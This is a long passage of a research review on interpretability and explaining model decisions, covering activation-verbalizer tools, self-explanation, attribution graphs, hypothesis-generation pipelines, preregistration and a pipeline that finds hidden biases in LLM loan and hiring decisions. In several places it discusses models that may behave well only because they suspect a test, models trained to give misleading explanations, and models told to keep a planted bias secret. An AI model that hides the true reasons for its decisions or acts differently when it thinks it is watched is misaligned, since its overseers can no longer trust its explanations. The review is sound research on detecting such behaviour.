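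The main reply comes from one of the researchers, in a note attached to the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. The test favors behavioral methods by construction, the note points out, because its right answers come from editing prompts and so include only causes that an edit can change. Internals should matter most where no such edit is practical. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm because it has recognized that the scenario is a test. Checking this from behavior alone would require a scenario that gives the model a chance to kill someone and still seems real, which is very hard to write.

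That is a fair point about what the experiment covers. But the tool can't be checked in cases where nobody can run the edit, and it has just failed to help on easier ones. The note also calls the test fair and counts the result against the tools. A tool may still be useful for detecting that a model suspects it is being tested, but this alone doesn't show that the suspicion caused the good behavior.

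The tools could have helped explain some of the behaviors in CHIVE. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers made a similar mistake about the effect of position. A tool that picked out "first in the list" would have been useful because few readers would think of it.

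### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A tool that turns activations into text is usually a language model with knowledge of its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tool's descriptions come from the activations or from that knowledge. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about the original's activations, such as what currency is used in the country the original had just read about. Across six kinds of fact, the trained copy was right 64% of the time, the same as an ordinary copy that saw only the text and the question.

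The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On most kinds of question, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as good as answers based directly on the activations. A high score on such tests may therefore show only that the activations preserve the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this problem as a reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate.

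To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target model on their biographies, which included details such as each person's country and favorite food. When these details matched what the names suggested, the describing model named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, this fell to 3%, and the describing model's answers fit the original biographies better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. With made-up names and details, the describing model got nothing right.

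The reverse experiment is even more worrying. This time the describing model had learned the made-up biographies and the target model had not. The describing model still gave the "right" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the detail, although the target's activations could not have contained them. (There were at most ten possible answers for each detail, so some of these were probably lucky guesses, but from a list that only the describing model knew.)

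The zero for made-up people is weaker evidence than it looks, because the activations may not have held much to describe. In a related experiment, a simple classifier trained on the activations recovered only 18% to 38% of such details. The experiments also used small models and older methods. But the CHIVE results, which came from newer tools, are also consistent with descriptions mostly repeating the prompt.

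### Models that explain themselves

If the describing model's own knowledge interferes with its description of the target model, the target model might be the best choice to describe itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, calls this idea the privileged access hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model interpreting itself can use information about its internal computation that nobody could reliably recover from its behavior.

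Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model can learn to predict its own behavior better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how Qwen's output would change after an intervention. When the intervention replaced some of Qwen's activations, Qwen's predictions were exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama's 54.1%. When it removed a hint from the prompt, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without the training, Qwen scored only 5.0% and 8.9% on the two tasks, so these results are no reason to trust an ordinary model's account of itself.

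Part of the gap on hints arose because Llama was bad at the task even when explaining itself. But each model explained itself better than it explained the other. A difference in skill can't account for that, because it would affect a model's explanations of both. Nor can one model being easier to explain, because then both models would have explained that one better.

A model's advantage in labeling its own features may have less to do with self-knowledge than with compatible activation formats. Llama 3.1 8B labeled its own features better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did, but the larger model improved considerably after Li and colleagues trained a converter to match its activations with the smaller model's. They suggest that similar activations make a model a better explainer.

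Other results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behavior more than explanations by other models do, even when the other models are stronger. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about one of the two models, and the other model predicted its behavior as well as it did itself. They don't know why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who used nearly the same models. One possibility is that CHIVE's behaviors are so varied that both models were still learning general patterns in the target's behavior, and a benefit from self-knowledge would appear only with more data.

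It seems most likely that models have a modest advantage on narrow tasks after special training, but this doesn't yet produce explanations that people can rely on. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behavior. The explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, so they misled strong predictors, though they helped weak ones.

### When the available explanation is false

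CHIVE's predictors saw whatever the target model had written. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues controlled the explanations by training models to give faithful ones, misleading ones or none. They trained 720 small models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. For example, a model that judged whether a request violated a policy might say yes if oversight was low, logging was off and the risk score was above 70. A misleading version would make the same decisions but attribute them to the user's trust score and other facts the rule didn't use.

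GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one other source of information, and proposed a rule the model might be following. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its answers matched the model's decisions.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
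| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations were faithful, asking for them worked better than any tool. An evaluation can therefore overrate a tool if the auditor never asks the model for its reasons, because the auditor might have learned just as much by asking. When explanations were missing or misleading, only gradients and the related method of relevance patching helped, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. A gradient measures how much the output would change if part of the input changed very slightly. Relevance patching refines this by treating the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers.

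Zhong and colleagues also found that, in the car scenario, whether a piece of information belonged to the rule accounted for 55% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only 2% for the logit lens, which reads off the words that each layer seems to be predicting. Logit lens scores depended mostly on which piece of information was being scored. The logit lens thus had a problem similar to that of the tools in CHIVE, which described what the prompt was about but not which part of it mattered. Gradients may do better because they approximate a small counterfactual edit. CHIVE didn't test gradients, so its negative result applies to tools that read activations, not to every method that uses a model's internals.

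Even the gains from gradients may come partly from a better search for rules. A simple program that searched for decision trees matching the ten examples, without access to the model's internals, scored 78.5% in the misleading condition, nearly the same as relevance patching. The program assumed the right type of rule, while GPT-5.1 had to work it out, as an auditor of a real model would. Still, the comparison shows how little the internals added even in a simple setting.

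### Naming the parts of an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a more ambitious attempt to explain a single answer. It is a diagram of the computation, running from the words of the prompt through internal features to the next word. Each connection shows how much one part contributed to another. A common way to estimate a feature's contribution to the output is

contribution = *m* × ∂*T*/∂*m*,

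where *m* is the feature's activation and *T* is the total score of the likeliest next words. If a feature's activation is 2 and *T* rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, its contribution is 1. Researchers drop the features that contribute little, but hundreds or thousands can remain even for a short prompt. They therefore gather related features into groups and name the groups.

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model completes with "Austin". Researchers have found a group of features that they call "Texas", which suggests that the model first works out the state and then its capital. But they also know the prompt, the answer and that Dallas is in Texas, so they would have expected "Texas" before looking at any features. Naming the groups of features by hand takes an hour or two per graph, and several research teams have automated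 it.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use the language model GPT-5 mini in two stages. It first describes each feature, without being given the prompt, based on five texts that activate the feature and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts these descriptions into named groups, this time given both the prompt and the target model's three most likely next words.

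As a null control, they grouped features at random. Given a group's description, a language model had to pick the one feature among ten that belonged to the group. It chose correctly 81% to 93% of the time with the automatic groups, depending on how many features they included, 67% with groups made by people, and 22% with random groups, compared with 10% for guessing. On a test with texts, the automatic and human groups scored 82% to 84% and the random groups 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

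This shows that the groups are coherent, which is fairly easy to achieve when they are assembled from similar descriptions, but not that their names are free of hindsight. The method found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, but that step can be inferred from the prompt and answer. The result is still worth taking seriously because suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely. Also, in the one case where the graph contained no features for the intermediate step, the method produced no group for it. A stricter control would falsely tell the grouping model that the answer was "Sacramento" and check whether a "California" group appeared.

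Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, limit the language model's role. The model reads the prompt, and the answer when one is available, and picks out the main concepts. It then writes four or five similar sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules classify each feature by where it activates across these sentences and name it after a word, so a feature that reliably activates on "Texas" gets that name. The answer can therefore influence which sentences the model writes, but the model can't choose the features' names directly.

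Birardi and Paulo tested the names by suppressing the features named for one state and amplifying those named for another, to see whether the model would give the other state's capital. They used two null controls. One amplified and suppressed random features, with the same number from each layer. The other used the features with the most influence in the graph, whatever their names. The table shows how often each method produced the intended answer.

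| Type of question | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters of paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These controls are much stronger than random grouping, because a meaningless name would give no control over the answer. The absolute rates are generous, though, since a swap counts as a success if any of seven combinations of groups works, and the researchers also searched for the best strength. Some groups, such as "Say (Austin)", promote the answer directly, so amplifying that group can produce "Austin" even if the model never used "Texas" to reach its original answer. The swaps are good evidence that the names describe what the features can do, but weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer.

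*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the naming model the most information. The model receives the prompts with the influential words marked, and the possible next words with each group's effect on them. Another model then tries to predict the sizes of these influences and effects from the description. For eight groups in questions about state capitals, the correlation was 0.77 for the inputs and 0.81 for the outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for descriptions written by people. This comparison does not include empty labels. The method also writes several descriptions and keeps the one that scores best on the same prompts, an advantage that the human labels did not have.

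## Proposers shown the decisions and tested on new cases

A proposer that is shown the decisions will often find concepts that fit them by chance. One remedy is to trust only the concepts that also fit decisions it was not shown. Most systems that do this come from research on comparing collections of text, such as speeches from two political parties. They could also help explain a lender's model by comparing the applications it refused with those it approved.

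### Describing how two collections differ

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) defines the task as finding a statement, such as "is military-related", that is true more often of texts in one collection than in another. One intended use was finding which inputs trigger a neuron.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, gathered 675 pairs of collections and split each collection in half. Their system could use only the exploration half. They kept the validation half for checking the results. The system works in three steps:

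1. GPT-3 reads a few random texts from each collection, along with the user's goal (for example, comparing the side effects of two drugs), and suggests how the first collection differs from the second. It gets fresh samples until it has produced 60 hypotheses.
2. A smaller model, Flan-T5, judges whether each hypothesis is true of texts in the exploration half. The system drops any hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001.
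3. The system repeats both steps with the collections swapped.

This left 3,296 hypotheses. With 60 in each direction for 675 pairs, the system would have tested 81,000. If none described a real difference, about 81 would still pass by luck. Luck can't explain most of the 3,296, although mistakes by Flan-T5 might explain some.

Checking hypotheses on the validation half required human judges, and testing just 21 hypotheses cost about $1,500. Thirteen passed, but Zhong and colleagues had picked the 21 partly because they seemed likely to pass, so the result can't be used to estimate how many of the other 3,275 would.

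Zhong and colleagues corrected for the 21 tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is more lenient than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.10 × *k*/21, and keeps the first *k* hypotheses. They kept 13, which makes the cutoff 0.062 (they give it as 7%), whereas Bonferroni would have required a p-value below 0.0024. On average, no more than 10% of the hypotheses kept this way are false, or about one in these 13. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for promising leads, but a lender that uses each of the remaining concepts to explain why it refused an applicant should prefer Bonferroni.

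The differences also shrank on the validation half. For the five hypotheses that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail, the average difference between the collections had been 25 percentage points when Flan-T5 judged the texts, but was 11 when humans did. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers retest their best results, but here the judges changed as well as the texts, which may also have contributed.

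One of the 13 describes the errors of two AI models that had learned from different datasets to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The texts that only the second model got right were more often informal than those that only the first got right. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the first model was better at informal texts because its training data contained more informal language, but that would predict the opposite result. They may have mixed up the two groups when writing. Even so, the held-out test supports only the concept "informal", not their explanation for the difference.

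### Separating the search from the wording

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a system in which only one step uses the outcomes. A sparse autoencoder first learns features from the texts alone. A regression then uses the outcomes to pick the features that predict them best. GPT-4o labels each chosen feature from examples of texts that do and do not activate it. It doesn't see the outcomes, so it can't tailor its wording to them. The regression can still pick features that predict the outcomes only by chance, so the system's hypotheses need to be tested on held-out data.

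A feature that predicts the outcome is of little use if its label is wrong. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power the label can lose. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the feature (or the concept in its label), ignoring its sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

*S*(label) ≥ *S*(feature) − *δ*, where *δ* = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[label does not apply], Pr[feature is silent]).

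Precision here is how often the feature fires when the label applies, and recall is how often the label applies when the feature fires. For example, suppose a feature fires on 10% of loan applications, and the lender refuses 60% of those and 30% of the rest, so *S*(feature) is 0.30. If the label "self-employed" has a precision and recall of 0.9, then *δ* is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the refusal rates with and without the label must differ by at least 0.19. If precision and recall are both 0.7, *δ* is 0.33, which is larger than *S*(feature), so the label might still predict well but there is no guarantee that it will.

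*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports tests on three collections, with 20 concepts for each.

| Texts | Outcome | Training | Validation | Held out | Concepts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines (pairs) | Which got more clicks | 8,800 | 1,000 | 4,400 | 15 of 20 |
| Restaurant reviews | Star rating | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15 of 20 |
| Speeches in Congress | Speaker's party | 114,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 15 of 20 |

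The researchers used the validation texts to choose the size of the autoencoder and saved the held-out texts for the final test. GPT-4o-mini then marked which held-out texts each label applied to, so the test evaluated the labels themselves rather than the autoencoder features they described. A concept passed if it predicted the outcome with a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 in a regression that included the other 19 concepts.

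The autoencoder for the speeches had 4,096 features, and a test on the training data would have had to correct for all of them. The test on held-out data had to correct only for the 20 concepts submitted to it. The correction for a held-out test depends only on how many concepts a proposer submits, so it can be made even when nobody can count how many the proposer considered.

Testing on held-out cases works only if those cases are new. The same headline sometimes appeared in several experiments, so the researchers kept every headline out of the held-out data if it was in the training data. They also kept excerpts from the same speech on one side of the split. A lender would have to do the same with repeated applications from one person.

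Only 20 of 60 concepts passed for HypoGeniC, a method that shows a language model labeled examples and prompts it for hypotheses. This is weak evidence against showing a proposer the outcomes, because HypoGeniC also used a smaller model to propose its concepts and, for the reviews and speeches, much less training data. Several of its concepts were also near-duplicates, which makes it harder for each to pass alongside the others.

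HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but partly by using concepts such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates a low rating. A held-out test can't detect this kind of leakage, because a concept that restates the decision, such as "poor credit risk" for a refused loan, would predict new decisions just as well as old ones.

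### What people prefer in chatbot responses

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to datasets in which people choose the better of two chatbot responses. Developers train models on these choices, often without a clear idea of which features of a response people favor.

For each dataset, an autoencoder learned 32 features from the differences between paired responses. GPT-5 read five pairs with high values of a feature and described what distinguished the responses, without being told which one people had preferred. It wrote five candidate labels from different samples, and the researchers kept the one that best matched the feature on 300 held-out pairs. On average across seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 labels matched their feature significantly after a Bonferroni correction for 32 features. Correcting for all 160 candidate labels would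 raise the correlation required for significance from about 0.18 to about 0.21, which would probably eliminate few of the significant labels.

The researchers then measured how well each feature predicted people's choices, adjusting for response length. They took the ten strongest features from each of five datasets, and 47 of the 50 were significant predictors when tested together. If they ranked and tested the features on the same pairs, the p-values are somewhat too small, although choosing from only 32 candidates limits this bias.

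Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, even refusals of harmful requests. They reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a model that predicts preferences. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would get 25%. Changing the votes and retraining the model gives better evidence than another correlation would of what the model learned from those votes, but it doesn't show why people voted that way.

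*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to compare the models themselves. It reports that Grok-4 explicitly asked for more context more often than GPT-5, by 45.6 points. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends generating concepts on a large scale and applying formal statistical tests to them on the same scale.

### Postcode and income

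A concept can pass a test on new cases even if it influenced none of the model's decisions. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and refuses everyone who earns less than $40,000. Half of the applicants live in the north of the city, where 80% of them earn less than that. The other half live in the south, where 20% do. After reading some of the decisions, a proposer suggests that the model refuses people with northern postcodes.

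That concept matches 80% of the model's decisions. On 20 new applications, it has an 80% chance of matching at least 15 decisions, which an empty concept would do only 2% of the time. On 1,000 new applications, it would almost certainly pass. A larger held-out test is better at ruling out luck, but it can't rule out postcode, because postcode does predict the decisions.

The same thing happens with real data. In the speeches that HypotheSAEs analyzed, the concept most predictive of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and the majority party handles much of its routine business, so the phrase probably reflects who was running the chamber more than what Republicans believed. In one of the preference datasets, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points,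 even though 75% of the people choosing were in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, so people were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. For example, someone who wanted ideas for a formal outfit got advice about renting clothes to help the environment.

One way to deal with this is to compare only similar cases. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, build on HypotheSAEs by letting researchers name other factors, called covariates, that might explain a difference. Their main method sorts the texts into groups by covariate and subtracts the group's average from each feature and each outcome:

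adjusted feature = feature − its average in the group,
adjusted outcome = outcome − its average in the group.

It then selects features that predict the adjusted outcome, giving extra weight to texts from small groups. In the loan example, the groups would be applicants above and below $40,000. The model refuses everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so every adjusted outcome is zero and there is no variation for postcode to predict.

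Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of bills in Congress, arranged so that they knew the true differences between two sets. They scored each proposed concept 1 if it matched the true one, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. When the relevant topics were rarest, the adjusted method averaged 0.73 and the unadjusted one 0.39. Giving a language model the covariates in its prompt did not consistently help, even with GPT-5.4, so the adjustment has to happen in the statistics. This fits the earlier finding that models are poor at setting a fact aside when told to.

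The main method assumes that a concept counts in the same direction in every group. If self-employment counted against low earners but in favor of high earners, the two effects could cancel out. For such cases, Xu and colleagues offer a second method that lets a feature's effect differ between groups. This method scored 0.60 when the true differences reversed between two periods, compared with 0.48 without adjustment.

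The evidence from real data is weaker. For helpfulness, experts gave 3.1 out of 5 to the concepts that only the adjusted method found, and 2.5 to those that only the unadjusted method found. But there were just five concepts of each kind and two experts per dataset, and a helpfulness rating doesn't show that a concept is the cause. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't correct for a covariate that nobody names. If nobody thinks of income, for example, northern postcodes will still look like a reason for refusal.

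For decisions made by an AI system, a counterfactual edit is a better test because nobody has to think of the rival explanation. The decision depends only on the system's inputs, so changing only the postcode on an application holds fixed everything else that could affect the decision, including inputs nobody has considered. The table shows what would happen to a refused applicant who earns $30,000 and lives in the north.

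| Application | If the model uses income | If the model uses postcode |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, north (original) | Refused | Refused |
| $30,000, south | Refused | Approved |
| $60,000, north | Approved | Refused |

The two models agree on the original application and disagree on both edited ones. Karvonen and colleagues used the same principle when they edited prompts in CHIVE.

Edits can still make a factor seem irrelevant when it matters. If the model refuses anyone with a low income or a northern postcode, an applicant with both will still be refused unless both are changed together. A single applicant may also be far from the point where a factor changes the decision, so it is safer to edit many applications and count how many decisions change.

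Concepts in free text are harder to isolate than a postcode. The news website, for example, showed readers different headlines for the same article at random, so any real difference in clicks must come from the headlines. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show that "being surprised" was what attracted readers. Testing that would take two headlines that differ only in whether they mention surprise, and it is difficult to add or remove surprise without also changing the length or tone.

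An edit also shows what the model uses, but not why it learned to use it. A model that never receives applicants' incomes may learn to use postcode as a substitute. Changing the postcode would then change the decision, and postcode would correctly explain the refusal, even though the model learned to use it only because it correlates with income.

### Fixing the test in advance

A held-out test loses its value if researchers can keep adjusting it until a concept passes. They might try several scorers, drop awkward cases or lower the threshold. Preregistration prevents this because researchers publicly record their predictions and plans before running the experiments. For the loan concepts, they would record the concepts, how they will choose new applications, how they will decide whether each concept applies, the edits, the null control and the number of matches needed.

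Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, recommend that AI research adopt preregistration. The public record lets reviewers distinguish a prediction from a hypothesis formed after seeing the results. AI publishing venues do not require preregistration, although NeurIPS hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. Researchers in other fields report that it causes stress and lengthens projects, but they generally recommend it.

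In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a network of 104,448 weights to track nested brackets. Before the analysis, McCann set four numerical thresholds for judging a description of how the network works.

| What the test compares | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the description and the network | Divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
| Weights of the description and the network | Squared error below 0.001 | Passed automatically |
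| Predicted and measured effects of replacing one component's activity with its average | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |
| Predicted and measured losses when one component is disabled | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |

Changes to the original plan made three of the tests impossible to fail. McCann had intended to write the description as a separate program, but instead built it from the trained network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. The planned method for predicting each component's effect also worked badly, with correlations from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. Its replacement, integrated gradients, gives the measured effect by mathematical necessity, apart from small rounding errors. McCann acknowledges that passing these tests is no evidence for the description, but describes a change in the training method as the project's only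 deviation from the plan. These two changes seem more important.

So fixing a threshold in advance is not enough. The test must also be one that a wrong explanation could fail. The record still lets readers see what changed. The tests became meaningful when McCann applied the description to other networks trained on the same task. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, well below the threshold. McCann investigated this failure and concluded that the networks compute the same function in internal coordinates that are rotated relative to each other.

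That discovery was not in the plan, and a common objection to preregistration is that exploratory work needs freedom. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially powerful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. Nobody can register a concept before thinking of it, so a rule that allowed only registered concepts would eliminate much of the benefit of letting a proposer see the decisions.

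The objection is a good reason not to restrict the search, but it doesn't apply to the test. A proposer can explore half of the decisions without restriction, and researchers can register its best concepts before anyone looks at the other half. In psychology or medicine this can be expensive, because each new case may need another participant. An AI system can usually decide another thousand applications at little cost, so researchers can explore all the existing decisions and generate new ones for the test. This also makes it easy to cheat by privately running the model on the test cases before registering anything. Cheating would be much harder if somebody else chose the new applications after registration.

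## Proposers that never see the decision

A held-out test detects concepts that fit the old decisions by luck. Another remedy is to hide the decisions from the proposer so that it can't tailor its concepts to them. Physicists and forensic scientists use this kind of blinding, though usually to protect a measurement or comparison rather than a search for concepts.

### Hidden results in physics and forensic science

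Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, introduce the idea with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to add numbers by tapping out the answer with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst proposed a trial in which nobody in the room knew both numbers. Hans could no longer answer, because he had been responding to cues that people gave without noticing.

The physicist Frank Dunnington took a similar precaution against his own bias in the early 1930s. His measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio depended on an angle in his equipment. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and he measured it only after finishing the rest of the analysis.

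Blind analysis spread through particle physics after about 1990. In one common version, a computer adds a secret random number to the result. Researchers can then decide which data to discard and which corrections to make without knowing whether a choice moves the result toward the one they expect. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, who with the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued for wider use of the method, told Stanford News (2015) that researchers can keep exploring after they lift the blind, but have to report those later analyses as "post-blind", and therefore less credible.

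Forensic examiners can't stay blind throughout, because they eventually have to compare the evidence with a sample from the suspect. In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed releasing information in stages. Examiners first analyze the trace from the crime scene by itself. After seeing the suspect's sample, they can revise that analysis only within limits, and they have to state how confident they are. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert would study the disputed document before seeing anything the suspect wrote. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on analyzing the trace first after it wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, partly because an official review had found circular reasoning in the case.

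Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, measured how much irrelevant information can affect people's judgments of faces. They showed 149 people a picture of a criminal and three possible matches, each with a randomly assigned confidence score presented as the output of facial recognition software. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the criminal, faces with a score of 98 averaged 4.21, those with 90 averaged 3.58 and those with 84 averaged 3.20. However, the scores made no difference to which face people finally picked, and the participants were not trained examiners.

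A proposer's job differs from these because a proposer has to explain the decisions. Dunnington didn't need to know his angle until the end, but hiding the decisions from a proposer removes evidence as well as the temptation to rationalize.

### From 30 applications to a tested concept

Arcuschin and colleagues built their search for hidden influences on language models around a decision-blind proposer. For loans, it works as follows:

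1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications, but no decisions, and lists concepts that might affect a decision. For each concept, it writes one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing it.
2. Another model deletes duplicate concepts. GPT-4.1-mini then follows o3's instructions to write pairs of applications, one with the concept and one without.
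3. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs for each concept. The pipeline keeps the concept only if at least 75% of those pairs differ in little else.
4. The target model decides the original applications and gives its reasons. If it cites a concept in more than 30% of its responses, the pipeline drops that concept, because the aim is to find influences that the model leaves out of its reasoning.
5. The target model decides both versions of each pair. The pipeline starts with about 200 pairs per concept and doubles the number at each stage. It stops early if the concept's effect is already clear or has almost no chance of becoming so.
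6. A statistical test checks whether the concept changed the decisions. The pipeline also drops the concept if the model cited it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The target model's responses are first used at step 4. From then on they determine which concepts are kept, but they can't affect which concepts o3 proposed or how it worded them. The list also has a known length, so the researchers can correct for the size of the search.

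The test in step 6 is McNemar's, which ignores every pair where both versions got the same decision. If the concept has no effect, each remaining pair is equally likely to favor either version, like a coin flip. Suppose a model decides 2,000 pairs that differ in how formal the writing is, and its decisions differ in 200 of them. In 130 it approves only the formal version, and in 70 only the informal one. Formality therefore raises the approval rate by (130 − 70) / 2,000, or 3 percentage points. The test statistic is

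(130 − 70)² / (130 + 70) = 18,

which gives a p-value of about 0.00002. If the list has 100 concepts, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, so formality passes. The actual tests used 766 to 2,493 inputs per concept.

The researchers studied seven target models on loans, job applications and university admissions. The table shows some of what they found.

| Task | Favored version | Models affected | Rise in acceptance rate (points) |
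|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female applicant | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicant, usually shown by name | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Speaks Spanish | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Minority applicant | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the version that described him as Caucasian, treating the income as a sign of possible fraud. It approved the version that described him as African American and called the same income strong.

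The pipeline reported 52 biases, counting each model separately and sometimes counting several wordings of the same bias. A third of them have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict their small p-values. This is probably because the intervals come from a method for comparing two separate groups, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide.

It is not very impressive that o3 proposed gender and race, because it was prompted to consider what might sway a "malicious or biased human" and to look for protected attributes. English proficiency and formality are better evidence that a blind proposer can come up with something less obvious.

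Explaining refusals in general would also require leaving out the filters in steps 4 and 6. In the hiring task, living near the job raised the acceptance rate by 20 points, far more than anything in the table, but the pipeline discarded this concept because it appeared as a reason in the model's output.

### Planted biases and confounded edits

To check the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. For each of 20 concepts, they instructed the model to approve applications that had the concept and reject those that didn't, or the reverse. In half of the 80 tests, the model had to keep the bias secret, and in the other half it had to cite the concept openly. The pipeline was supposed to report the secret biases and drop the open ones. It did so correctly in 92.5% of the tests, dropping all 40 open biases and detecting 34 of the 40 secret ones (85%). In the six misses,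 it mistakenly judged that the model had cited the concept.

This is good evidence that the edits can reveal a strong hidden influence, but it doesn't show what the proposer overlooks. The 20 concepts came from the pipeline's own list, so o3 had already thought of them. A test of coverage would have someone who hasn't seen that list plant the biases, and would then count how many of them o3 names.

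The planted biases were also much stronger than the natural ones, which averaged 3.4 points. The researchers estimate that the pipeline typically has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4 to 5 points, so it probably misses many smaller ones. None of the 80 tests used a concept with no influence, so the 92.5% doesn't show how often the pipeline raises a false alarm.

Step 3 removed 235 of 556 concepts, or 42%, because the edits changed too much besides the concept. For example, edits meant to shorten a résumé also deleted the applicant's accomplishments. Edits meant to vary the prestige of a school replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree. GPT-5.2's ratings of these edits are imperfect, but in a sample of 75 pairs, 80% were within one point of a human's rating on a five-point scale.

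Dropping confounded concepts prevents false conclusions, but it also left the pipeline unable to test résumé length or the applicant's age and seniority. A proposer that saw the decision would have the same trouble, because it is hard to write edits that change one of these concepts without changing others.

### Concepts taken from a single question

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, use a similar method on individual questions, to check whether a model's explanations cite what influenced its answer. GPT-4o reads a question and lists the concepts in it, without seeing the target model's answers. It then rewrites the question to remove or change one concept at a time, and the target model answers each version 50 times. The effect of an edit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

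effect = Σ *P*_edited(*y*) log [*P*_edited(*y*) / *P*_original(*y*)],

where the sum covers every possible answer *y*. If there are several edits of the same concept, the researchers average their effects.

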